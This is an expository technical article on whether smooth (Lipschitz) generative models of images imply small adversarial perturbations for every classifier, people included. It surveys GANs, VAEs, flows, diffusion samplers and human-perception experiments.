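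*Caffarelli Estimates under Lipschitz Perturbations* (2026) examines whether guarantees like Caffarelli's still hold when the logarithm of the density is changed by a function with a bound on its slope but not on its curvature. Two equal clusters with σ = 1 fit this case, because their density is that of a single Gaussian multiplied by a factor whose logarithm has a slope of at most ℓ = D/2. The minimum L for these clusters is exp(ℓ²/2), so any general guarantee of this kind must allow L to grow at least that fast with ℓ.

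### Heavy tails

A Lipschitz generator also cannot produce extreme values too often. For one-dimensional data, the isoperimetric inequality implies that the share of data more than r above the median is at most 1 − Φ(r/L). This bound falls roughly as exp(−r²/2L²). A distribution whose tails shrink more slowly than this for every L is not a Lipschitz image of Gaussian noise.

One such case is the two-sided exponential distribution, which has density ½e^(−|x|). Mikulincer and Shenfeld note that it is log-concave but that no Lipschitz map produces it from a Gaussian, so Caffarelli's theorem does require a positive κ. *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows* (2019) proves a related result for other kinds of noise, that a Lipschitz map cannot turn a light-tailed distribution into a heavy-tailed one. That paper counts the two-sided exponential as light-tailed, so ruling it out here depends on the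 noise being Gaussian.

Common neural networks are Lipschitz, so this limits many generators. *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (2026) draws this conclusion for standard normalizing flows, which transform noise through a series of invertible steps. Bounded noise is even more limiting. *Pareto GAN* (2021) describes a GAN with uniform noise that was trained on a mixture of two Cauchy distributions, which have very heavy tails, but generated only values between −15 and 15. For financial data and anomaly detection, *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models* (2025) recommends developing latent distributions with heavier tails.

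Images with a fixed range of pixel values have no heavy tails in pixel space, so this restriction matters less for them than separation between classes. Even where tails are too heavy, the probabilistic modulus can sometimes still give a useful bound. For the two-sided exponential, the order-preserving generator multiplies distances by 0.8 at the centre and by about 5 at the value that one data point in a million exceeds. Excluding a tiny share of latent vectors therefore keeps the modulus moderate. The Cauchy distribution is harder to handle because this factor rises from 1.25 at the centre to about 85 at the value that 1% of the data exceed.

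## The smoothness of GANs, VAEs, flows and diffusion models

If data lie in well-separated clusters, any generator that reproduces their distribution exactly must have a large Lipschitz constant. But photographs may not form such clusters, and trained generators only approximate their data. A real generator could therefore be smooth enough for the 2018 bound to imply small adversarial perturbations, especially since some training methods limit how much a generator stretches distances.

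### How small the constant has to be

For ten equally likely labels, the theorem places a quarter of the data within 0.158L of a decision boundary. For that distance to be within 1% of the average image length, L can be at most 0.063 times that length, or about 1.9 for 32 × 32 colour images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Assuming equally likely labels is reasonable for trained GANs, since Issenhuth and colleagues found that each class made up between 8.3% and 11.9% of the images generated by a GAN trained on CIFAR-10.

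The normalised constant L′ is L multiplied by the average latent length and divided by the average image length. Its highest allowed value is therefore 0.063√d:

| Generator | Latent dimension d | Average latent length | Highest L′ for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 100 | 10 | 0.63 |
| StyleGAN2 | 512 | 23 | 1.4 |
| Diffusion model, 32 × 32 colour images | 3,072 | 55 | 3.5 |
| Diffusion model, 256 × 256 colour images | 196,608 | 443 | 28 |

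The DCGAN for CIFAR-10 has an effective L′ of up to 6, which is up to ten times its target. The targets for diffusion models look easier to reach, but L′ also grows with √d unless L falls, and differences in brightness between images limit how far L can fall.

If a real-valued function has Lipschitz constant L and its input is a standard Gaussian vector, its output has a standard deviation of at most L. The position of g(z) along any fixed direction in image space is such a function of z, so L is at least the data's standard deviation in every direction. In one direction, all pixel values increase equally. If images have n pixel values and the average brightness of an image has standard deviation b across the data, the data's standard deviation in this direction is b√n. An image's length is about r√n, where r is the root-mean-square pixel value. A limit of 1% therefore requires b to be at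 most 0.063r, whatever the resolution or latent dimension.

For CIFAR-10 with pixel values from 0 to 1, r is about 0.53, so the average brightness of an image could vary with a standard deviation of only about 3% of the range from black to white. With pixel values from −1 to 1, the figure is below 2%. A collection that includes both night scenes and snow will vary more. If the standard deviation were 10% of the range, the theorem's limit for a quarter of the images would be at least 3% of the image length on the first scale, or 6% on the second. This counts against Fawzi and colleagues' expectation that larger latent spaces might give very small bounds for photographs.

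The robustness of the MeanSparse network leads to a similar conclusion. Assuming that AutoAttack finds every successful perturbation, it implied that an exact generator of CIFAR-10 has an L of at least 6.6 for pixel values from 0 to 1. With d = 3,072, L′ is then at least 12, or at least 26 for pixel values from −1 to 1. Both bounds are well above 3.5.

A sharper theorem might avoid the problem of brightness. If one latent coordinate controlled brightness, we could hold it fixed and apply the isoperimetric inequality to the other coordinates. The bound would then depend only on how much the generator stretches those other coordinates. It would be informative for classifiers that use several labels at each brightness level, as an accurate classifier of photographs normally does.

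### GANs

Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix in a network by its largest singular value, so that the matrix cannot lengthen any vector. Salmona and colleagues list BigGAN and SAGAN among the GANs that use it in their generators. If a network consisted only of such matrices and activation functions with slopes between −1 and 1, its Lipschitz constant would be at most 1.

BigGAN does not meet that limit. Zhang and colleagues estimated constants of 9.4 to 14.9 for its classes, and their method tends to underestimate them. Spectral normalisation controls the weight matrices, but other parts of the network can still stretch distances. For example, a skip connection adds a block's input to its output, which can double distances even if the block has a constant of 1. Normalisation layers can also multiply their inputs by large learned factors.

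A strict limit on the generator's slope can prevent a GAN from learning clustered data. Salmona and colleagues trained GANs with one latent number on 50,000 samples from two equally likely Gaussian clusters, with standard deviation 1 and means at −10 and 10. With spectral normalisation, the generator concentrated on one cluster. They then replaced it with a penalty that pushed the generator's steepest slope towards a target of 5, 15 or 25. At higher targets, the generator began to cover both clusters but also became more likely to omit parts of them.

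By the isoperimetric inequality, these targets limit how closely a generator can match the data. If a generator with L = 5 puts equal shares of its outputs below −5 and above 5, at least 68% of its outputs lie between those values. The minimum is 26% for L = 15 and 16% for L = 25. Less than one in a million real data points lies between −5 and 5. A generator that matched the data distribution exactly would need an L of about 5 × 10²¹.

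StyleGAN2 uses path-length regularisation instead. During training, it picks a random direction in image space and measures how strongly small latent steps can change the image in that direction. It then penalises differences between this strength and its running average. This makes the stretching more even but not necessarily small, since the average can rise. The latent steps are taken in an intermediate vector, which a separate network computes from the Gaussian one, so the penalty does not control the whole map from Gaussian noise to images.

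The bound could still be tighter if the generator stretched the latent space more evenly. In the DCGAN experiment, much of the gap between the bound and the measurements probably came from latent directions that change an image a lot without changing its class.

### VAEs

A VAE's training discourages its decoder from stretching distances. For each training image, the encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution of latent vectors, and the decoder reconstructs the image from a random draw. Noise of standard deviation s in each latent coordinate adds about s² times the sum of the decoder's squared slopes to the expected squared error. The encoder could reduce this error by shrinking s, but the training objective also penalises distributions much narrower than the standard Gaussian. Salmona and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Kumar and Poole that describes this effect as an implicit regularisation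 of the decoder's Jacobian.

Their own experiments support this. They gave the VAE decoder the same architecture as the GAN generator, with 33,537 parameters, and trained both on pairs of clusters at different separations. The decoder had much smaller Lipschitz constants than the generator and placed many more outputs between the clusters. As the separation grew, both constants soon fell far below the minimum an exact generator needs.

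Both models also put about as little probability in the middle as their Lipschitz constants allowed. In this one-dimensional case, the isoperimetric inequality was therefore close to an equality for trained networks. Making the networks deeper did not close the gap to the required constants. The decoder's constant rose only linearly as its depth increased from two layers to six, and the GAN became unstable. Longer training raised the decoder's constant roughly logarithmically, and skip connections did not help either model reach larger constants.

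Salmona and colleagues repeated the comparison with images, using 10,000 noisy copies each of one handwritten 3 and one handwritten 7. Neither the GAN nor the VAE learned to produce proper noisy copies, although both had 784 latent coordinates, one for every pixel. Both models did better on all the real 3s and 7s in MNIST with only 20 latent coordinates, though the VAE still produced intermediate shapes and the GAN's outputs were less varied than the data. Salmona and colleagues suggest that the real digits were easier because their classes are less separated. If so, a generator of real digits can also be much smoother than a generator of noisy copies.

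### Invertible flows

A normalizing flow is a generator with an exact inverse, so the probability density of any data point can be calculated. Its latent space must have as many dimensions as the data. Researchers often train a flow to map data to noise and use the inverse to generate data.

For clustered data, this inverse must be very steep. The map from data to noise has to squeeze the nearly empty space between two clusters into a thin layer of latent space, because a thicker layer would contain too much Gaussian probability. The inverse has to stretch that layer back to the full width of the gap. For two equal clusters of standard deviation σ with means 12σ apart, it stretches distances at the midpoint by a factor of at least 66 million σ. The stretching falls off quickly away from the midpoint, but an error of one ten-millionth in the latent vector can still move the output by more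 than σ.

Unlike other generators, flows must also preserve the topology of their latent space, a result Salmona and colleagues attribute to Cornish and co-authors. A Gaussian covers the whole space in one piece, so an invertible flow cannot turn it into two pieces or a ring. The circle generator from the first section can produce a ring with a Lipschitz constant of only 2π because it is not invertible and maps many latent values to the same point. Invertibility can therefore require a large Lipschitz constant even for connected data.

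### The sampling map of a diffusion model

In a diffusion model with a deterministic sampler, all the randomness comes from the initial noise, so the sampler is a function from a Gaussian vector to an image. Brosse and Dalalyan (2026), in *Universal Local Error and Realized Amplification for the First-Order EDM Predictor*, analyse a common version. It starts with an image of pure noise, with standard deviation 80 in each pixel value, and reduces the noise level in steps. At each step, a network predicts the noise-free image, and the sampler moves the current image part of the way towards that prediction, or halfway if the step halves the noise level.

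The latent vector has one coordinate for every pixel value, or 3,072 coordinates for a 32 × 32 colour image. With perfect predictions and infinitely many small steps, the map from the latent vector down to any positive noise level is invertible, so such a sampler is also a flow.

The 2018 theorem requires the Lipschitz constant of the whole map from initial noise to final image. Researchers more often measure the network's constant, which describes a single prediction. The two can differ enormously because the sampler applies the network many times. If each of 1,000 steps stretches a difference by 5.1%, together they stretch it by a factor of about 4 × 10²¹, which is almost the factor needed for the clusters at −10 and 10.

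In one dimension, an ideal deterministic sampler must stretch this much. Sampling paths cannot cross, so the sampler preserves the order of latent values. It is therefore the order-preserving generator from the previous section, which has the smallest Lipschitz constant of any exact generator.

Salmona and colleagues' diffusion model reproduced the clusters at −10 and 10 well. It put fewer outputs between them than the GAN did, even though its network had a smaller Lipschitz constant than the GAN generator. They think this is because the model applies its network repeatedly. They expect the whole map to have a much larger constant, but they did not measure it.

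Their sampler also added fresh noise at every step. It used ten noise levels with 100 steps each, so its full latent vector consists of the initial noise and 1,000 further noise vectors, or 784,784 coordinates for a digit with 784 pixels. The theorem also covers such samplers if L accounts for all these coordinates. The diffusion model also kept the two noisy digits apart, although it did not produce them in the correct proportions.

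*A Noise is Worth Diffusion Guidance* (2024) gives another example where we can infer little about the whole map from noise to image from the smoothness of the network. It reports that a noise-prediction network's Jacobian is close to the identity matrix, except near the end of sampling. Early in sampling, the image is almost entirely noise, so the network can nearly copy its input. The diversity of the final images comes from small departures from copying, which accumulate over many steps.

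### Singularities near the end of sampling

Some studies of diffusion models have found infinite Lipschitz constants, which would make the bound useless if they applied to the whole map. In *Lipschitz Singularities in Diffusion Models*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2023) proved that the rate at which a noise-prediction network's output changes with the time variable typically goes to infinity as sampling nears its end. They also tested a model of 256 × 256 face photographs by giving the network the same noisy image with slightly different time inputs. The change in output divided by the difference in time became extremely large at low noise levels.

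This singularity is in the time variable, whereas L bounds how much the output changes when the initial noise changes. In one of their examples, the data are standard Gaussian, and the ideal noise prediction is the current image multiplied by its noise level, which changes infinitely fast at the end. But the deterministic sampler leaves every latent vector where it started, so the whole map has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

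Yang and colleagues avoided the singularity by dividing the last part of sampling into intervals and giving the network the same time value throughout each one. This also made the network less sensitive to changes in the image. When they added noise of scale 0.2 to partly denoised images, the standard model's predicted final images changed 42.0% more than their model's. This test covers only the end of sampling, so it does not give a value for L.

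Other singularities do involve the image itself. *Tackling the Singularities at the Endpoints of Time Intervals in Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that the function a diffusion model learns cannot remain Lipschitz up to the end of sampling. The same difficulty arises in flow matching, which trains a network to predict the velocity that moves noise towards the data. *Distribution estimation via Flow Matching with Lipschitz guarantees* (2025) shows that this velocity has no universal Lipschitz constant without assumptions about the data. Under certain assumptions, *Flow matching achieves almost minimax optimal convergence* (2024) derives a constant of order 1/t, where t is the time remaining.

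Such estimates give weak bounds on the whole map. If the velocity has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1/t, the usual calculation allows differences to grow by a factor of 1,000 between t = 1 and t = 0.001, and this factor grows without limit as t approaches zero. The bounds in *High-accuracy and dimension-free sampling with diffusions* (2026) grow even faster. For data within a ball of radius 1, they allow a rate of 5/t² near the end of sampling, which permits growth by a factor of e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷, between t = 0.5 and t = 0.1.

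Actual growth can be much smaller because a Lipschitz constant doesn't distinguish expansion from contraction. A velocity field that rapidly pulls nearby images together has a large Lipschitz constant but makes the sampling map smoother. *Regularity of the score function in generative models* (2025) uses a one-sided condition, which limits only expansion, to prove that the ideal deterministic map from Gaussian noise to the data has a finite Lipschitz constant for sufficiently regular distributions.

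A finite constant can still be very large. *A Quantitative Approximation Framework for Flow Distillation in Diffusion Models* (2026) derives a growth bound for Gaussian mixtures that depends on the largest distance between the cluster means. It also notes that sampling can greatly amplify differences when the clusters are well separated. *The Information Dynamics of Generative Diffusion* (2025) describes such amplification as symmetry breaking, in which tiny differences in noise decide between outcomes that had been equally likely.

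### Measurements in trained diffusion models

Even for a single prediction, the largest stretch is difficult to measure exactly. *Conditioning Matters* (2026), a paper on image editing, notes that the Jacobian matrix has tens of thousands of rows and columns, too many to store, so it estimates the stretch with power iteration. This method repeatedly applies the Jacobian and its transpose to a vector until the vector turns towards the most stretched direction. To avoid rare numerical spikes, the paper reports the 95th percentile of the estimates along a sampling path. The percentile leaves out the largest values, much as Fawzi and colleagues' probabilistic modulus does, so it is an estimate for typical images and not an upper bound.

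Brosse and Dalalyan used the same technique on a class-conditional diffusion model of CIFAR-10. At 128 noisy test images, they estimated the most that the network stretches any small difference in its input, and used this to calculate whether a sampling step would shrink all small differences. Based on the 90th percentile of the estimates, steps would shrink them all at noise levels above about 8.9, so most of the expansion would have to occur at lower noise levels.

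At a noise level of 0.004, near the final level of 0.002, a difference in a random direction shrank at a rate of 82 per unit of noise level, while one in the worst direction grew at a rate of about 208. If these rates stayed constant down to the final level, the first difference would shrink by 15% and the second would grow by about 50%.

Multiplying together the largest stretch of each step would give an upper bound on L, but the bound could be very loose because the worst direction may change from step to step. Using a one-dimensional mixture of four Gaussian clusters, Brosse and Dalalyan measured how much the later steps amplified errors in the distribution of samples and compared this with an estimate based on the strongest expansion anywhere. On a logarithmic scale, the estimate was between 11 and 143 times too high, depending on the number of steps. The expansion occurred mostly in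 narrow bands between the clusters, while the errors lay mostly elsewhere.

Better models may also be less smooth. *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (2026) compares three versions of the image generator SiT: a small one, a large one, and one with improved training. The better generators had larger Jacobian eigenvalues, especially in the early and middle steps. The paper's explanation is that the small model turns nearby noisy images into similar pictures, while the better models turn them into very different ones. If this also holds for the whole sampling map, the 2018 bound will loosen as generators improve.

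None of these studies reports a Lipschitz constant for the whole map of a diffusion model of images, and none computes the 2018 vulnerability bound for one. *Geometric Decoupling* (2026) describes earlier work on the geometry of diffusion models as mainly about other questions, such as the curvature of sampling paths. There is therefore no measured L′ to compare with the target of 3.5, although the arguments from brightness and robust classifiers suggest that L′ would exceed 3.5 for an accurate model of photographs.

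Power iteration could cover the complete sampler by passing a small change through all its steps at once. This would measure the largest stretch of the whole map near a given latent vector. A search over fixed-length changes to the latent vector, like the gradient ascent used for DCGAN, would then estimate the probabilistic modulus. For a class-conditional model, such as the one Brosse and Dalalyan studied, this estimate would go into Zhang and colleagues' bound for conditional generators.

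### Smooth interpolation and small Lipschitz constants

A generator can have a large Lipschitz constant even if its images change gradually along a path in latent space, which is the usual sign of smoothness. *Smooth Diffusion* (2023) aims to make such changes more gradual in diffusion models. At each training step, it measures how strongly a change in the noise affects the predicted image and penalises deviations from a constant. Like StyleGAN2's path-length regularisation, this makes the stretching more even but not necessarily small. The penalty applies to single predictions, so it does not directly control the whole sampling map.

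An interpolation is too coarse to show how smooth the generator is at the distances that matter for the bound. Two random latent vectors with 3,072 coordinates are about 78 apart, so consecutive frames in a 100-frame animation are about 0.78 apart in latent space. With ten classes, the bound places at least a quarter of the data within 0.158 of another class, which is about a fifth of that step. An animation also follows only one path and may miss the directions that the generator stretches most.

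A change that looks small can also be large in pixel distance. In a 32 × 32 colour image that is black on the left and white on the right, moving the edge sideways by one pixel changes 96 pixel values from 0 to 1 or back. The image moves a Euclidean distance of 9.8, about a third of the Euclidean norm of a typical photograph of that size. A generator can therefore produce a natural-looking animation of a moving object and still have a large Lipschitz constant.

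Conversely, when one photograph fades into another, the image moves by the same small distance in every frame. The pixel values change as smoothly as possible, but the frames in between look like double exposures.

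## Human observers as classifiers

The 2018 theorem covers any rule that gives each image one label, including a person who sorts photographs into categories. Fawzi and colleagues therefore conclude that if a smooth generator with a high-dimensional latent space produces natural images, small perturbations must change people's answers for many of those images, whatever the classification task. So if people resist small perturbations, as many researchers assume, no such generator can produce natural images.

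Both possibilities could be true. People could be vulnerable for reasons unrelated to the theorem, even if every exact generator of natural images has a large Lipschitz constant L.

### The fixed-label premise

The theorem assumes that an observer gives the same image the same label every time. It applies to each observer separately, so different observers need not agree. For *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025), Wei, Zhang and colleagues generated handwritten digits near the decision boundaries of neural networks and collected 116,715 answers from 246 people. The answers varied noticeably for more than half of the images. Networks trained further on one person's answers predicted that person's answers about 5 percentage points better than networks trained on the whole group's, so some of the variation reflects stable differences between people.

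A person who gives the same image different labels on different occasions does not meet the theorem's assumption that the label depends only on the image. We could define the label as the person's most frequent answer, but a perturbation that changes this label may only lower the chance of answering "cat" from 51% to 49%. We could instead treat the answer as a function of the image and the person's momentary state, such as where their eyes are pointing. The theorem then applies to each state, but each state may require a different perturbation, and an attacker does not know which state the person is in.

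Inconsistent answers also complicate the argument that any classifier of high-dimensional inputs, human or machine, must have adversarial examples if it makes some errors on inputs with random noise. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) attributes this argument to Ford and co-authors.

Adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value of a photograph is a generator with Lipschitz constant L = σ, regardless of the number of pixels. By Gaussian isoperimetry, if an observer mislabels 1% of the noisy pictures, at least half of all the noisy pictures lie within 2.33σ of a mislabelled one. For a 224 × 224 colour image with values from 0 to 1, noise with a Euclidean length of 30 has a σ of about 0.077, so this distance is about 0.18, or 0.1% of the image's length.

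This striking vulnerability would exist only if people's errors depended on the picture. If people mislabel noisy pictures only through lapses of attention, their most frequent answer for each picture may almost never be wrong. Half of the noisy pictures could be further than 1% of the image's length from an error only if the error rate were below 10⁻¹³⁰. No experiment could measure such a rate, but it is not absurd, because random noise almost never produces a recognisable object.

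### Perturbations made with standard networks

Researchers designed the following experiments to compare human and machine vision, not to test the theorem. They measured how often particular perturbations affect people, whereas the theorem concerns the smallest perturbation that would change an answer.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by a rapid series of random patterns. The participants chose between two categories, such as cat and dog. The researchers designed the adversarial perturbations to fool ten networks at once and changed pixel values by up to 32 on a scale from 0 to 255. Each network had an added layer that blurred the image roughly as the eye does.

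People made more errors on these images than on control images with the same perturbation flipped upside down. Veerabadran and colleagues, reporting what appears to be the same data, put the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. In another condition, participants had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" or "dog" for an aeroplane altered to make the networks classify it as a dog. They chose the category targeted by the perturbation more often than chance.

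Elsayed and colleagues report that the perturbations generally did not fool people who had unlimited time. In a later test with images of cats and dogs and no time limit, Veerabadran and colleagues found an error rate of 13.5% for perturbed images and 8.9% for the controls. They acknowledge that such large perturbations may work partly by hiding important parts of the image.

Under the theorem, a person who glimpses an image is a different classifier from the same person with time to study it, so evidence that people are vulnerable at a glance does not show that they are vulnerable when they can look longer.

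Veerabadran and colleagues also tested smaller perturbations, of 2 to 16 levels out of 255, without a time limit. In each of three experiments, nearly 400 people saw two altered versions of the same picture and chose the one that looked more like a given category. In one experiment, for example, a participant might decide which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. With changes of only 2 levels, people made the choice that the perturbation favoured 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a neural network that had not been used to create the perturbations.

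This is a change in preference between two images, not a change of label. When people classified single images, they made few errors even when the images were changed by 16 levels. A slight bias can change a person's most frequent answer only if their answers for that image were already nearly tied.

### Perturbations made with robust networks

Perturbations have much larger effects when researchers design them with networks trained to resist attack. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed 119 people images for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine animal categories. They limited the Euclidean length of the perturbations and set the largest main limit at 30 because people's object recognition seemed robust to random perturbations up to that size.

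Perturbations from a standard network had almost no effect on people, even at this budget. When the perturbations came from a robust network, about 90% of answers no longer named the original category. When a perturbation was designed to produce a particular category, people chose that category about 60% of the time, compared with a chance rate of 11%. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, but the experiment did not test unlimited viewing.

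The theorem would guarantee a comparable result only if the generator were fairly smooth. With nine equally frequent labels, it guarantees that at least 90% of images are within 30 of a differently labelled image if L is at most 28. But if the average brightness of the photographs has a standard deviation of 10% of the range from black to white, L must be at least 39 by the brightness argument from the previous section. The theorem then guarantees at most 79%. Most of the effect may therefore come from how people recognise animals rather than from a limit on all classifiers.

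In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested their best network on a standard robustness benchmark, in which an attack can change CIFAR-10 pixel values by up to 8/255. The attack fooled the network on 2,629 of 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team classified these attacked images and then the originals. Their average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions.

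Using these answers and GPT-4's, the team judged that 727 of the attacked images no longer clearly showed their original category. For 39% of these, most participants chose the same wrong category as the network. The team estimated average human accuracy on all 10,000 attacked images at 90.46%, assuming that people would correctly classify every image the network got right. The attack did not cause all of the remaining errors, since people also misclassified some of the small, blurry originals.

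The study is small, and its participants were members of the research team, but it shows that a standard attack can change what people see in some images. In those cases, a network's new classification is not necessarily an error.

As a rough comparison, the DCGAN limit for CIFAR-10 is 10% of the average image length for a quarter of the images. With pixel values from −1 to 1, the attack could move an image by up to 12% of that length, but it seems to have changed the human label for fewer than a tenth of the images. This does not contradict the limit, because the attack targeted a network and could not concentrate its changes on a few pixels. A perturbation designed for a particular person might succeed more often.

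### Pixel distance and visibility

The table converts the perturbation sizes to a common scale, with assumed pixel values from 0 to 1 and an assumed root-mean-square value of 0.5, or 0.53 for CIFAR-10. For the larger photographs, it uses Gaziv and colleagues' estimate that two typical 224 × 224-pixel images are about 130 apart, adjusted for the reduced contrast in Elsayed and colleagues' experiment. Where a study limited the change to each pixel value, the percentages are maximums.

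| Study | Perturbation limit | Share of image length | Share of distance between images | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 32/255 per value | 25% | 55% | More errors after a brief glimpse |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | 2/255 per value | 1.6% | 2.3% | Preference of 52% in paired comparisons |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | 16/255 per value | 13% | 19% | Few errors on single images |
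| Gaziv and colleagues | Euclidean length 30 | 15% | 23% | About 90% of answers leave the original category |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 8/255 per value | 6% | 9% | Estimated accuracy of 90% on attacked images |

Perturbations of similar size had very different effects depending on how researchers made them. The perturbations that changed most answers were nearly a quarter as large as the distance between two unrelated photographs, so they were not small in the sense of the dilemma.

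The percentages do not measure how visible a perturbation is. A perturbation with a Euclidean length of 30 can change every pixel value by 0.077 or turn a black 17 × 17 pixel square white. The square is obvious but rarely changes what the picture shows. Fawzi and colleagues note that their theorem bounds the norm of a perturbation, not how easily people can perceive it, and they leave bounds for perceptual distances as an open problem.

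Whether people notice an alteration to an image must be measured separately from whether it changes the label they give, because either can happen without the other. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey in which 330 people judged whether images had been altered, with changes of 1, 2, 4 or 8 levels out of 255.

### Evidence for each side of the dilemma

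A method would provide strong evidence that small perturbations fool people if it changed their considered answers for a large share of ordinary photographs, using perturbations of about 1% of the image's Euclidean length. For Gaziv and colleagues' images, 1% is about 1.9. With their most effective network, the perturbations had to reach about 9 to make people choose a prescribed category more than 10% of the time. Even a successful method would not show that natural images have a smooth generator, because the theorem is only one possible explanation.

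Failed attacks are weak evidence that people are robust. If Gaziv and colleagues had used only standard networks to generate perturbations, they would have found almost no effect on people at a budget where perturbations from robust networks changed most of their answers. They describe their results as lower bounds on human sensitivity because their networks are imperfect models of human vision.

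Later work confirms that robust networks' categories do not always match people's. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reports a search of BigGAN's latent space for images that two robust networks confidently assigned to different categories. Sixty people then chose between the two categories for each image, with no time limit. The networks predicted individual answers only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about the same as guessing, while the majority answer of other participants predicted them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. A better model of human vision might therefore reveal shorter perturbations that change people's answers.

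Two studies compared people's and machines' labels for adversarial images, but neither shows how much an image must change before a person labels it differently. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often anticipate the labels machines give to these images, whereas *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled for the choice of images and answers.

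The theorem applies to every task, so one task with balanced labels and a robust rule is enough to make the case against a smooth generator, even if people are not robust at recognising objects. Suppose a person sorts photographs into a brighter and a darker half by calculating their average pixel value. If average brightness follows a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 10% of the range, half of the 224 × 224 photographs need a perturbation of more than 26 to move to the other half. That is about 13% of the image length, and it again implies that any exact generator has an L of at least 39. This rules out a generator smooth enough to make every classifier vulnerable to tiny perturbations, but people could still be vulnerable to such perturbations when they recognise animals or faces.
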